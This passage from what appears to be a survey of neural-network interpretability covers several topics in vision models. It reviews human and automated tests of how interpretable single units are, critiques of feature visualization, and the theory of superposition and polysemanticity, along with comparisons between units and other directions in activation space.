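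Experimenters can remove the clue by leaving out the weakly activating references. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a forced-choice study that did this. Participants saw only references that strongly activate a unit, and a control group saw none.

### Replacing the participants with a score

Tests with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), therefore replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating references, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a test image $q$ and the images in a set $E$. For each test image, the method calculates

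$$\Delta(q) = s(q,E^+) - s(q,E^-)$$

The estimated probability of a correct choice is then

$$p = \sigma\bigl(\alpha\,[\Delta(q^+) - \Delta(q^-)]\bigr)$$

where $q^+$ and $q^-$ are the strong and weak test images, $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a probability, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small share of the human results. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 trials.

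The score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy on individual units, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data would allow. The researchers also used the score to choose units of InceptionV1 and ResNet-50 that should be especially easy or hard. These predictions held in a test with 236 new participants.

The score accurately predicts how well people do on the test, so it has the same limitation as the test. Suppose any two images of the same kind have a similarity of 0.8 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.2. For a unit that responds only to cats, a new cat image has $\Delta = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. For a unit whose references are half cats and half cars, the same image has $\Delta = 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.3$. The weak test image has $\Delta = 0$ in both cases. The mixed unit scores lower but still above chance, and a unit with one fairly varied feature could get the same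 score.

Because they did not have to pay participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 networks. Each network's average score was between about 0.80 and 0.91, and InceptionV1 had the highest. Units in networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.54. Much of the difference between networks came from a group of units that scored little better than chance. Wider layers tended to score higher, which fits the idea that fewer features have to share a unit when a layer has more units, though wider layers may also differ in other ways.

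A high score can also mean that a unit responds to something very simple. The researchers measured the scores of a ResNet-50's units before and during training. The untrained units already scored above chance, apparently because many of them depended on colour. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first of 100 passes through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. They suggest that training first produces detectors for colours and simple shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones.

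They also tried the score on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few learned directions, and found no systematic difference from ordinary units. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, scored such directions differently. They used a captioning model to describe each patch of an image, then gave a language model the descriptions and activations for five strongly activating images and had it write an explanation. From that explanation, a language model predicted the activations on ten other images. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

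Chiaburu and colleagues validated this score in a user study. Established measures of interpretability did not correlate with the score or with one another, so a direction that looks interpretable on one automatic measure may not on another. Their test images were five from the top of the range and five chosen at random, so a weaker facet would affect the score only if a random image happened to contain it.

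### Asking where and what

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants could not solve by eliminating a wrong image. They showed participants a synthetic picture of a feature, nine photographs that strongly activate it, and heatmaps marking where it is active in each photograph. Some participants then clicked where they thought the feature was in a new image, and others described the feature in their own words.

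The click score depends on how hot the chosen spot is in the new image's heatmap. A spot of average heat always scores 50 out of 100, so the scale is the same for small and spread-out features. The trials used 559 fixed images, each paired with the three features that mattered most to the network's classification of it. These images need not be the ones that activate a feature most, so a facet missing from the references is more likely to appear than in the forced-choice tests.

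The study analysed answers from 377 participants about six vision transformers. The features were directions learned by sparse autoencoders, so the results are not about single units. A transformer trained on labelled images scored 86. Four general-purpose models of the same size, trained without such labels, scored between 71 and 80. Performance on other tasks did not explain the gap, which agrees with the earlier finding that better networks are not easier to interpret.

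Participants also rated their confidence in their descriptions. Confidence was highest for DINOv2, the model with the lowest click score and the least agreement between different people's descriptions. Confidence is evidently a poor guide to whether someone has understood a set of pictures.

### How a network processes synthetic pictures

Prediction tests treat the network as a closed box. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, looked inside, to see whether a synthetic picture activates the same units as the photographs it is supposed to explain. They used output units of InceptionV1, because training assigns each of these a known class. For every earlier layer, they measured three average correlations between patterns of activation: between two photographs of the same class ($r_{\text{same}}$), between photographs of different classes ($r_{\text{diff}}$),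 and between a class's photographs and its synthetic pictures ($r_{\text{pic}}$). They then rescaled the third:

$$\frac{r_{\text{pic}} - r_{\text{diff}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{diff}}}$$

The value is 1 if the picture resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if photographs of the class have a correlation of 0.5 with one another and 0.3 with photographs of other classes, a picture whose correlation with them is 0.32 has a value of 0.1.

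The similarity values were close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In those earlier layers, the response to a photograph of a cat was about as similar to the response to a synthetic picture of a cat as it was to the response to a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the synthetic pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its synthetic pictures mislead while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes.

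The conclusion may be somewhat too strong, because the comparison includes every unit in a layer, whether or not it affects the output in question. A synthetic cat with no background could activate the "cat" output through the same units as a photograph does, yet differ on hundreds of units that respond to grass or sofas. Geirhos and colleagues accept that simple features may differ, but reasonably argue that layers known for detecting parts of objects should respond alike. A more direct test would compare only what each unit contributes to the output. The result also concerns output units, whose visualizations have to pass through the whole network, and the mismatch may be smaller for hidden units closer to the input.

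### What the highest point can guarantee

The same paper examines what a visualization could guarantee in principle. It treats a unit as a function $f$ that takes an image, represented as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and returns an activation between 0 and 1. A visualization provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those activation values. The reader may use any rule to predict $f(x)$ for a new image $x$.

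Always predicting the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation requires no visualization and is never wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error. For any rule and any unit, there is another possible unit with exactly the same visualization on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. This holds for neural networks in general, for networks trained to reduce their errors on a set of examples, and for piecewise linear functions, which include ReLU networks. A second theorem extends the result to the easier question of whether the activation $f(x)$ is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

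Even a unit that only computes a weighted sum can defeat the reader. Let $c$ and $r$ be the amounts of cat and car in an image, each between 0 and 1, and compare two units:

$$f_1 = 0.9\,c + 0.1\,r \qquad f_2 = 0.1\,c + 0.9\,r$$

Two units can both have their highest activation, 1, when an image contains a cat and a car, and their lowest, 0, when it contains neither. Their visualizations are therefore identical. For a car alone, one unit has an activation of 0.1 and the other 0.9, but the visualizations don't show which is which. A unit's visualizations are guaranteed to predict its behaviour only under strong conditions, for example if the function it computes is constant or is a straight line in a single variable. If the function is known to change very slowly from one image to the next, a reader can at least tell whether the activation for a new image is closer to the unit's highest or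 lowest value.

The theorem is consistent with the 82% that people achieved with synthetic pictures. It concerns the worst error over all possible images, including ones that look like noise, whereas the experiments measured average success on photographs. It shows that a misleading unit could exist, not that training often produces one. It also assumes that the reader has only the two extremes. In the example, a single photograph of a car with its activation would distinguish the two units. People succeeded because real units and real photographs are more regular than the theorem requires, but a picture alone cannot establish that a particular unit is regular in that way.

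### Replies in defence of the pictures

Geirhos and colleagues consider feature visualizations useful for exploring a network but object to using them to confirm a hypothesis. An essay from Explainable Intelligent Systems, a research project on explainable AI, takes a similar position for a different reason. Researchers repeatedly adjusted their visualization methods until the results made sense to people, for instance by suppressing fine patterns that units respond to strongly. An intelligible picture is therefore weak evidence that the unit itself is intelligible, since researchers would have changed the method if the pictures had looked like nonsense.

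The essay still defends the pictures because they show the most intelligible facet of what a unit does. This modest defence keeps the pictures as a source of ideas but drops the assumption that they are complete, which reading one feature from each unit requires. The work on curve detectors fits this defence well, because the pictures were one of seven lines of evidence and tests with drawn curves could have shown them to be wrong.

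Another reply is that nobody should use synthetic pictures alone. *Feature Visualization* warned in 2017 that they would never give a complete understanding by themselves, and Geirhos and colleagues recommend combining them with dataset examples. The experiment with covered images tested a mixture of five photographs and four synthetic pictures, and people did no better with it than with either kind alone. This is evidence against using the combination to find which part of an image drives a unit. The combination may still help people discover a second facet, which the task did not require.

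## Why training puts several features on one unit

Pictures, counts and prediction tests can show that a unit responds to several things, but they can't show why training made it that way. The most direct clue comes from a circuit in InceptionV1 that Olah and colleagues traced in 2020.

Layer 4c of that network contains a unit that detects cars and seems to detect nothing else. It responds to wheels at the bottom of its input window and to car windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over a number of units that seem mainly to detect other things, particularly dogs.

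The network had already isolated the car before combining it with dogs. This rules out the explanation that the network recognized cars and dogs through the same intermediate steps, which would have made mixing them hard to avoid. Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are in some sense "deliberate". Training has no intentions, so a more careful conclusion is that mixing the two either reduced the network's errors or did too little harm for training to undo it. The main theories of polysemanticity differ over which is true.

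Olah and colleagues favour the explanation that putting several features on one unit frees other units. InceptionV1 has to tell apart about a hundred breeds of dog, and spreading the car feature over dog units frees a unit for more important work. A later layer can still recover both features as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together. The researchers called this arrangement superposition.

### How more features than units can fit in a layer

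A layer with $m$ units has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. If the angles need only be close to 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with $m$. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, give a lower limit on the overlap. When $n$ directions share $m$ units, at least one pair must have a cosine similarity, positive or negative, of at least

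$$\sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

in size. For 1,000 features in 100 units, this is about 0.095, so a tenfold excess of features does not force any two of them to overlap much.

The overlap still has a cost, called interference. If feature $i$ has the direction $w_i$, of length 1, and the value $f_i$, then measuring the activations along $w_i$ gives

$$f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} \langle w_i, w_j \rangle f_j.$$

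The sum contains a little of every other feature that is present. With overlaps of 0.095, three other features at full strength add at most 0.29, but thirty could add 2.9, enough to hide the feature being measured. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head and no car. A ReLU in the next layer can also remove interference that stays below a threshold.

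### Four dog units and a car

Suppose a layer has four units, each with an activation of 1 for its own breed of dog and 0 for the other breeds. A car adds 0.5 to all four. A unit in the next layer computes

$$\text{car} = \operatorname{ReLU}(u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4 - 1.5).$$

A car alone gives a sum of 2 and an output of 0.5, while one dog gives a sum of 1 and an output of 0. The next layer can also detect the dogs, so the four units carry five features. For the first breed, $\operatorname{ReLU}(u_1 - 0.5)$ is 0.5, and for a car it is 0.

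Two dogs of different breeds also give a sum of 2, so the network falsely detects a car. How much this matters depends on the photographs. If each breed appears independently in 1% of images, two breeds appear together in about 6 images out of 10,000, while cars, if as common as each breed, appear in 100. In photographs from dog shows, the same arrangement would fail very often.

As in the earlier cat-and-car example, the stronger response would hide the weaker one. If an image has room for only one object, the visualizations of all four units would show dogs, and their top nine images would too, given enough photographs to choose from. None of these pictures would show the car feature, although the layer carries it and the next layer uses it. Sampling images from the whole range of activations would show that cars activate every unit at half strength, but a researcher looking at one unit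 at a time could easily dismiss the cars as noise.

Switching off any one of the four units would also reduce a car's sum to 1.5 and the output to 0. Removing what looks like a detector for one breed of dog would therefore stop the network from recognizing cars.

### Toy networks with known features

To find out whether training produces such arrangements, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data, so that they knew the features in advance. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. A value is 0 with probability $S$ and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and tries to rebuild it:

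$$h = Wx \qquad x' = \operatorname{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimizes the squared errors, each weighted by the importance $I_i$ of its feature:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how sparse they were. When every feature was always present, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs that pointed in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

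An even smaller case shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. The network estimates the first as $\operatorname{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\operatorname{ReLU}(-h)$. Both estimates are correct unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and both estimates are 0. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the expected squared error is $2p^2$. If the network instead stores one feature perfectly and always estimates the other as 0, the error is $p$. Sharing is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half, and at $p = 0.01$ its error is 50 times smaller. Shi and colleagues show that without the ReLU, even the best linear estimate leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained, no matter how rare the features are.

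Elhage and colleagues tested this case by training networks with different levels of sparsity for both features and different levels of importance for the second. The second feature was either missing, in superposition with the first, or alone in the dimension. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, which the researchers compare to a phase change in physics, such as water freezing.

These networks do not yet explain polysemantic units, because their hidden layer has no activation function to give its individual coordinates a special role. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five units. At each sparsity level, they examined the best of 1,000 trained networks:

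| Chance that a feature is present | Arrangement on the five units |
|---|---|
| 50% or more | Every unit has one feature |
| 20–50% | Three units have one feature each, and two units share three |
| 15% | Two units have one feature each, and three units share five |
| 12% | One unit has one feature, and four units share six |
| 5–8% | Five units share eight features |
| 4% or less | Each feature has its own pair of units |

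The last arrangement can represent all ten features because five units form ten pairs, one for each feature. Each unit belongs to four of these pairs, so it responds to four features. Even a researcher who knew all four would need to see which other unit was active to tell which feature was present.

The hidden ReLU doesn't help this network and only restricts how it can store features. Another experiment therefore used a task where the ReLU is useful, training networks with 40 units to compute the absolute values of 100 features. A dedicated circuit needs two units per feature, one for positive values and one for negative, so 40 units could serve only 20 features without sharing. When features were present at least 30% of the time, each unit represented one feature. A few slightly polysemantic units appeared at 10%, and at 0.1% all the units were highly polysemantic.

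At intermediate levels, many units had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, like the dog units in the four-unit example. Such a unit's strongest activations would come almost entirely from its main feature. Similarly, La Rosa and colleagues counted many more polysemantic units in a scene classifier when they included weaker activations.

Elhage and colleagues also point out that InceptionV1 has more polysemantic units in later layers. The theory predicts this trend because later layers detect more complex things, which are rarer. They are more confident that superposition occurs in real networks than that the pentagons and other shapes do. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, note that the original experiments covered only networks with unlimited training data. An ImageNet classifier trains on the same photographs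 many times.

### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the space in a layer as a budget that training divides among features. The capacity of feature $i$ is

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where the sum includes $i$ itself. Capacity is 1 for a feature whose direction is at right angles to all others, and it falls as others overlap with it. The capacities of all features together cannot exceed the number of dimensions.

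In the four-unit example, each dog overlaps with the car by 0.5 and not with the other dogs, so its capacity is $1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8$. The car overlaps with all four dogs, so its capacity is $1/(1 + 4 \times 0.25) = 0.5$. The total is 3.7 out of a possible 4. Adding the car reduces each dog's capacity by a fifth, which is worthwhile only if recognizing cars reduces the loss by more than the poorer separation of dogs increases it.

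More generally, a network at its optimum cannot gain by moving a little capacity from one shared feature to another. Features worth more than this common rate get a full dimension, and those worth less get nothing. Scherlis and colleagues calculated the division exactly for a small network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. The result depends on kurtosis, $k$, which is 3 for a bell curve and higher for a feature that is usually near zero but occasionally large. If $k$ is 3 or less, each feature gets all or nothing. If it is higher, a feature of importance $v_i$ gets

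$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1, where $\lambda$ is set so that the capacities use up the budget. With $k = 11$, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance is at least $\lambda$ and nothing if it is below $0.2\lambda$. At $0.6\lambda$ it gets half a dimension.

Under this account, cars might share units with dogs because dogs matter so much to an ImageNet classifier. But the car had its own unit in layer 4c and no longer had one a layer later. Importance can explain this change only if the car became less valuable relative to the other features competing for units. That is plausible because the later layer has more complex features to represent, but checking it would require a list of those features and their importance.

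### Sharing that begins by accident

Superposition explains polysemantic units by a shortage of units relative to features. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues describe an additional cause, which they call incidental polysemanticity. It can operate even when there are enough units for every feature to have its own.

In one study, researchers trained a network similar to the first toy network of Elhage and colleagues, but with at least as many hidden units as features and a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations. Training starts from random weights, so each feature begins with a slightly stronger connection to one unit than to the rest. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights by the same amount, while learning to represent the feature enlarges each weight in proportion to its size, so the largest weight grows and the others shrink to zero.

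Two features may by chance start with the same strongest unit. If their weights have the same sign, they interfere and one of them has to move to another unit. If the signs are opposite, one feature makes the unit positive and the other makes it negative. The ReLU at the output then keeps them from interfering, so nothing pushes them onto separate units.

A layer with $n$ features and $m$ units has about $n^2/2$ pairs of features. Each pair has a $1/m$ chance of starting on the same unit and a one-half chance of having opposite signs, so about $n^2/4m$ units should end up polysemantic. For 256 features, that is 64 units in a layer of 256, or 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with layers between these sizes matched the formula well. Adding units makes accidental sharing less common, but it disappears only when $m$ is far larger than $n$.

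Two differences limit how far the experiment applies to vision models. The training inputs each contained only one feature, so sharing a unit never caused an error. Photographs contain many features at once, so training would favor separating at least some of them. The shared units also relied on negative activations, which a channel of InceptionV1 cannot have after its ReLU. Unit 4e:55 responds positively to both cats and cars, so this arrangement cannot explain it, although a similar accident might. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the activations can produce incidental polysemanticity.

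Noise added during training could also spread a feature over several units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a hypothesis based on dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step. A feature that depends on one unit is lost whenever that unit is off, so training may favour redundant copies on other units for reliability rather than to save space. Those units would then respond to more than one feature.

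### Polysemantic units without superposition

Polysemanticity is an observation about how units respond, while superposition is a claim about how many features a layer represents and how their directions are arranged. Researchers often merge the two. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), for example, defines polysemanticity as one neuron encoding several features to accommodate the model's limited number of neurons, which builds one explanation into the definition.

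Units can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two units represent two features, cat and car, along the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, and there are only as many features as units, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each feature its own coordinate, with no interference. Shi and colleagues do not count this case as superposition, which they define as requiring overlapping directions and a single procedure that can recover all the features accurately.

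A ReLU would set the negative value in this example to zero. Two directions with no negative entries can be at right angles only if they have no unit in common, so a rotated pair can stay at right angles only if the layer shifts its activations upward. Elhage and colleagues saw this shift in a toy network whose hidden units had adjustable biases. Training made all the biases positive, and the ReLU had no effect.

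Even without a shift, units can be polysemantic when there is no shortage of space. Take two units with the activations

$$u_1 = \text{cat} + 0.5\,\text{car} \qquad u_2 = 0.5\,\text{cat} + \text{car}.$$

The directions overlap, but $u_1 - 0.5u_2$ equals 0.75 times the amount of cat, whatever the amount of car. Elhage and colleagues would not call this superposition, because there are no more features than units. It would count under Shi and colleagues' definition, because the directions overlap and both features are recoverable. So unless the researcher states the definition, a proof that a layer contains superposition may not mean that it holds more features than units.

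If a layer represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to more than one feature, though a person might not consider those features unrelated. It is less certain that a layer represents more features than it has units just because some of its units respond to several.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* accepts that superposition may cause some polysemantic units but questions whether directions are the right way to describe features. A ReLU network divides its activation space into regions with flat sides, called polytopes, and computes a different linear function in each. Activations that point in the same direction can therefore have different effects if they fall in different regions.

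The four-unit example has this property. One dog produces the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and the next layer detects no car. Doubling the activations to (2, 0, 0, 0) leaves the direction unchanged but raises the sum to 2, so the next layer detects a car. The directions still describe the features well here, as long as the description includes the threshold and the usual range of activations. The polytope view is a useful warning against reading a direction without those details, but it is less helpful for explaining why cars and dogs share units.

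### Reading and computing with shared units

The rest of the network may be unable to use the many features that a layer holds in superposition. Theory from 2025 and 2026 has concentrated on this problem. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of reading features when up to $k$ are present at once. With a fixed set of weights, the number of units must grow roughly with $k^2$ to guarantee a small error for every combination of features. For the same guarantee, it needs to grow only with $k$, apart from logarithmic factors, if a procedure solves a new optimization problem for each input.

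The stricter requirement applies more closely to a unit in the next layer because its weights are fixed, though its ReLU and the regularity of real images may help. On this view, superposition is limited mainly by how many features occur together, not by how many exist. A photograph of a busy street could be harder to represent than images drawn from a larger set of objects that rarely appear together.

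A network needs more units to compute new features than to store existing ones. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose results Shi and colleagues review, studied networks that must be able to compute any set of outputs from a family of simple logical operations. A layer of $m$ units can store a number of features that grows exponentially with $m$, but a network of that width and fixed depth can compute only about $m^2$ features. A single fixed task may need fewer units. Vision layers mostly compute new features from earlier ones, so estimates based on storage alone probably exaggerate how many features they can hold.

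A shortage of units does not always lead to sharing. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained 50 ReLU units to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the units were computing in superposition. Bhagat and colleagues (2026) then found that the task also included a small linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

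Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network on the clean version of the task. With a squared-error loss, it again served half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, each feature used five to seven units and each unit served ten to twelve features. The fourth power penalizes large errors much more heavily, so ignoring a feature completely increased the loss more than making small errors on all of them. The numbers of features and units were the same in both cases, and only the loss determined whether the units were polysemantic. Image classifiers usually train with neither of these losses, so the results don't transfer to them directly.

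### Which explanation fits trained vision models

Several findings from vision models fit both superposition and the alternatives. For example, units in wider layers have higher interpretability scores, but accidental sharing also becomes less common as a layer gets wider. A wider layer in superposition might even use its extra units to store more features and remain just as polysemantic.

The rise in polysemantic units towards the end of InceptionV1 is similarly ambiguous. A network can superpose rare features with little loss in performance, but these features also seldom occur together, so training does little to separate them if they overlap by accident. The trend is also uncertain because it was observed by browsing units.

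The car circuit is more informative because the simplest model of incidental polysemanticity places each feature on a single unit, whereas InceptionV1 spread the car over many. Superposition predicts this, but so does redundancy. To distinguish the two explanations, a researcher could switch off the dog units one at a time and measure how well later layers still detect cars. If the units hold redundant copies, losing one should have little effect, whereas in the four-unit example it prevents detection. A network that used superposition to spread the car over more units could fall somewhere in between.

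Training the same network several times from different random weights would also test whether the sharing is accidental. If it is, the combinations should mostly differ between runs. If car and dog features repeatedly shared a unit, the explanation would have to involve the photographs or the task as well as the starting weights. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, the combinations depended on the data: features tended to share a dimension if they never occurred together and to get separate dimensions if they always did. The same experiment could help explain the conjoined units in CLIP, whose concepts have similar names.

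The strongest evidence for superposition would be finding more accurately recoverable features than units. Counting them is easy in a toy network, where the researcher chooses the features, but there is no list of features for InceptionV1. Training a sparse autoencoder does not automatically produce one, because the researcher sets the number of directions it learns.

Superposition remains the most plausible explanation of the car circuit, because it explains both why the clean car detector is lost and why the car feature spreads over many units. The evidence for superposition in 4e:55 is weaker. Olah and colleagues list what activates the unit, but they do not trace its cat and car responses back to separate clean units or show how later layers tell them apart.

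## Comparing units with other directions in activation space

A unit is one direction in activation space. If features can lie along other directions, inspecting units makes sense only when units are better candidates for features than those other directions. Researchers first compared units with random directions, and later with directions fitted to labels or to the activations.

### Random directions and rotated axes

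Szegedy and colleagues made the first comparison in 2013, using AlexNet and networks that read handwritten digits. They collected the held-out images that activated a unit most, then did the same for random directions in the same layer. The images in each set had something in common, whether the set came from a unit or a random direction. For example, the digits that most activated one unit had an upper round stroke or a lower straight one, and those for one random direction had an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole, not in individual units. However, they judged the images by eye and did not count how many directions of each kind looked meaningful.

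In 2017, Bau and colleagues tested the same claim by counting interpretable coordinates before and after replacing the axes with random ones. The count should stay about the same if most directions are interpretable, and fall if training lines concepts up with units. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognize scenes and applied a random rotation, which turns all the axes together and preserves lengths and angles. Each new axis is a mixture of all 256 units, with a typical weight of about 1/16 on each.

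They then used Network Dissection's overlap scores to count how many different concepts had a detector. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts than the original. Smaller rotations reduced the count by less.

The rotation destroys no information. If $Q$ is the rotation and $g$ is the rest of the network, computing $g(Q^T r)$ from the rotated activations $r$ gives exactly the original outputs. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also froze the convolutional layers and retrained the later layers with and without a rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A small difference is expected because the first retrained layer computes weighted sums and can learn to undo the rotation. The result confirms that a network can be almost as accurate when its individual coordinates are far harder to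 interpret.

Zhou and colleagues also found fewer detectors when they repeated the rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on a different collection of scenes. These tests are good evidence that units are better candidates than typical directions, but they do not show that units are the best candidates, because a random rotation is very unlikely to produce the best directions.

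### How both results can hold

People who have looked at many directions report something between the two results. In 2017, *Feature Visualization* reported that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than units, though its published examples of random directions were hand-picked. Goh and colleagues had the same impression of CLIP in 2021. Neither paper gave a count.

The two experiments also measured different things. Szegedy and colleagues looked at only the strongest responses, while the overlap score covers a whole collection of labelled images, so a direction can do well on the first test and poorly on the second.

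Suppose a layer has one unit for cats and one for cars. A collection has 1,000 photographs of each, and the activation of the matching unit is spread evenly between 0 and 3. Consider the direction that weights the cat unit by 0.8 and the car unit by 0.6. Cats reach 2.4 along this direction and cars only 1.8, so the top images are all cats. Now mark every image above 1.2. This includes 500 cats and 333 cars, and the overlap with the label "cat" is

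$$\frac{500}{1000 + 333} = 0.375.$$

If the cat unit marked the same number of images, all 833 would show cats, and the overlap would be 0.83. The mixed direction looks like a cat detector in its top images, but it is much worse than the cat unit at detecting cats over the whole collection.

Zhou and colleagues found that, for most of the concepts they illustrated, the best single unit had better top patches and a higher overlap score than the best rotated direction. For heads, the rotated direction's top patches looked highly consistent, but its overlap score was lower than the best unit's.

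Similar images tend to have similar activation vectors, so they score similarly along almost any direction. The top images for a random direction may therefore look alike even if the direction has no special role. This is especially likely with handwritten digits, which come in only ten kinds. The same is true of units, so a coherent set of top images is weak evidence that a unit or direction represents a feature.

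### Why the axes may be favoured

The usual explanation for the advantage of units is the activation function. Suppose an earlier layer detects wheels and windows, each with a value of 0 or 1, and the next layer has a unit that computes

$$\text{car} = \operatorname{ReLU}(\text{wheel} + \text{window} - 1).$$

A unit that detects a wheel and a window together outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise. No weighted sum of wheel and window can do this, because a sum that responds to both together must also respond to at least one of them alone. The threshold creates the new feature, and since ReLU applies a threshold to each unit separately, the feature appears on that unit's axis. For the feature to lie along a diagonal, at least two units would have to compute it.

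This pushes training toward putting newly computed features on single units, but it applies less to features that a layer only passes on. In toy networks, Elhage and colleagues studied a competing pressure to represent more features than there are units.

Other parts of a network may weaken the alignment. Zhou and colleagues found far fewer interpretable units in an AlexNet trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training. They suspect that batch normalization makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes. However, standard batch normalization rescales each unit separately, so it also depends on the choice of axes.

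No such reason applies to the residual stream of a transformer, because no activation function acts on its coordinates. If the stream's axes were arbitrary, each feature would spread over all of them. In a stream with 1,280 coordinates, a feature would typically contribute about 1/36 of its size to each. The coordinates for one word would then resemble draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Elhage and colleagues measured the kurtosis in a language model in 2023 and found values far above 3, which fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. Like the outliers described earlier, this shows that training can make the stream's axes special even though the architecture does not.

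### Predicting a concept from one unit or many

Random directions are a weak baseline. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) compared units with directions trained to detect particular concepts. They mainly studied an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and used the labelled images from Network Dissection.

One task was to mark the pixels that show a concept, for the 682 concepts with pixel labels. As in Network Dissection, unit $k$ counts as active where its activation $A_k$ is above the 0.5% threshold $T_k$. The method learns a weight $w_k$ for each unit and computes

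$$M = \sigma\Bigl(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k > T_k]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one, and $\sigma$ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. A position counts as showing the concept if $M$ is above one half. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and the rest 0 reproduces detection by a single unit. The other task was to decide whether a concept appears anywhere in an image, using each unit's average activation, for 1,189 concepts.

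In the last convolutional layer, the learned combination matched or beat the best single unit for 75.7% of concepts when marking pixels and 88.1% when classifying images. In the first layer, the figures were 91.6% and 87.8%. High shares are expected because a single unit is a special case of a combination, so with enough data and successful training, a combination should almost never do worse. When it did do worse, the concepts mostly had few training images or involved very small objects. In the last layer, 103 of the 133 classification failures were for concepts that appeared in at most 20 images.

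The size of the improvement is more informative. Even for colours, combinations scored up to four times as high as single units. Part of the gain in marking pixels may arise because one unit can mark only 0.5% of all positions, while several can cover more of a large object. Combinations also did better at classification, which has no such limit.

To find out how many units a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept only the units with the largest weights and retrained. In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 units, performance at marking pixels peaked at 8 units for materials and parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. On the classification task, scenes needed about 15 units, and most other categories stopped improving by 50. Most concepts therefore involve many units, but well under half the layer. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023)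 later used the versions with one unit, 16 units and the whole layer as baselines for its own method.

Concepts also shared units. Unit 66 in the last convolutional layer responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, which a person could call one feature. In the first layer, about 15% of units were each the best detector for at least 20 concepts on the pixel task. Some sharing was unavoidable because there were 682 concepts, an average of 10.7 for each unit in that layer. The best unit for a concept may also still detect it poorly.

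The results for single units and for combinations of units partly agree. For about 82% of concepts in the last convolutional layer, units that detected the concept better on their own also tended to get larger positive weights in the combination. So a unit's label often describes its contribution to a concept that other units also help to represent.

Still, a direction that predicts a label is not necessarily a feature of the network. On the pixel task, the directions for "dog" and "cat" had a cosine similarity of 0.81. Fong and Vedaldi had trained each direction only on images containing its concept, so the dog direction had to separate dogs from their surroundings but not from cats in other photographs. A visualization of the dog direction might show a generic furry animal. The direction's neighbours also depended on the task. When the task was to tell images with dogs from images without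 them, the direction nearest to "dog" was "muzzle", with a cosine similarity of 0.73.

### Finding directions without labels

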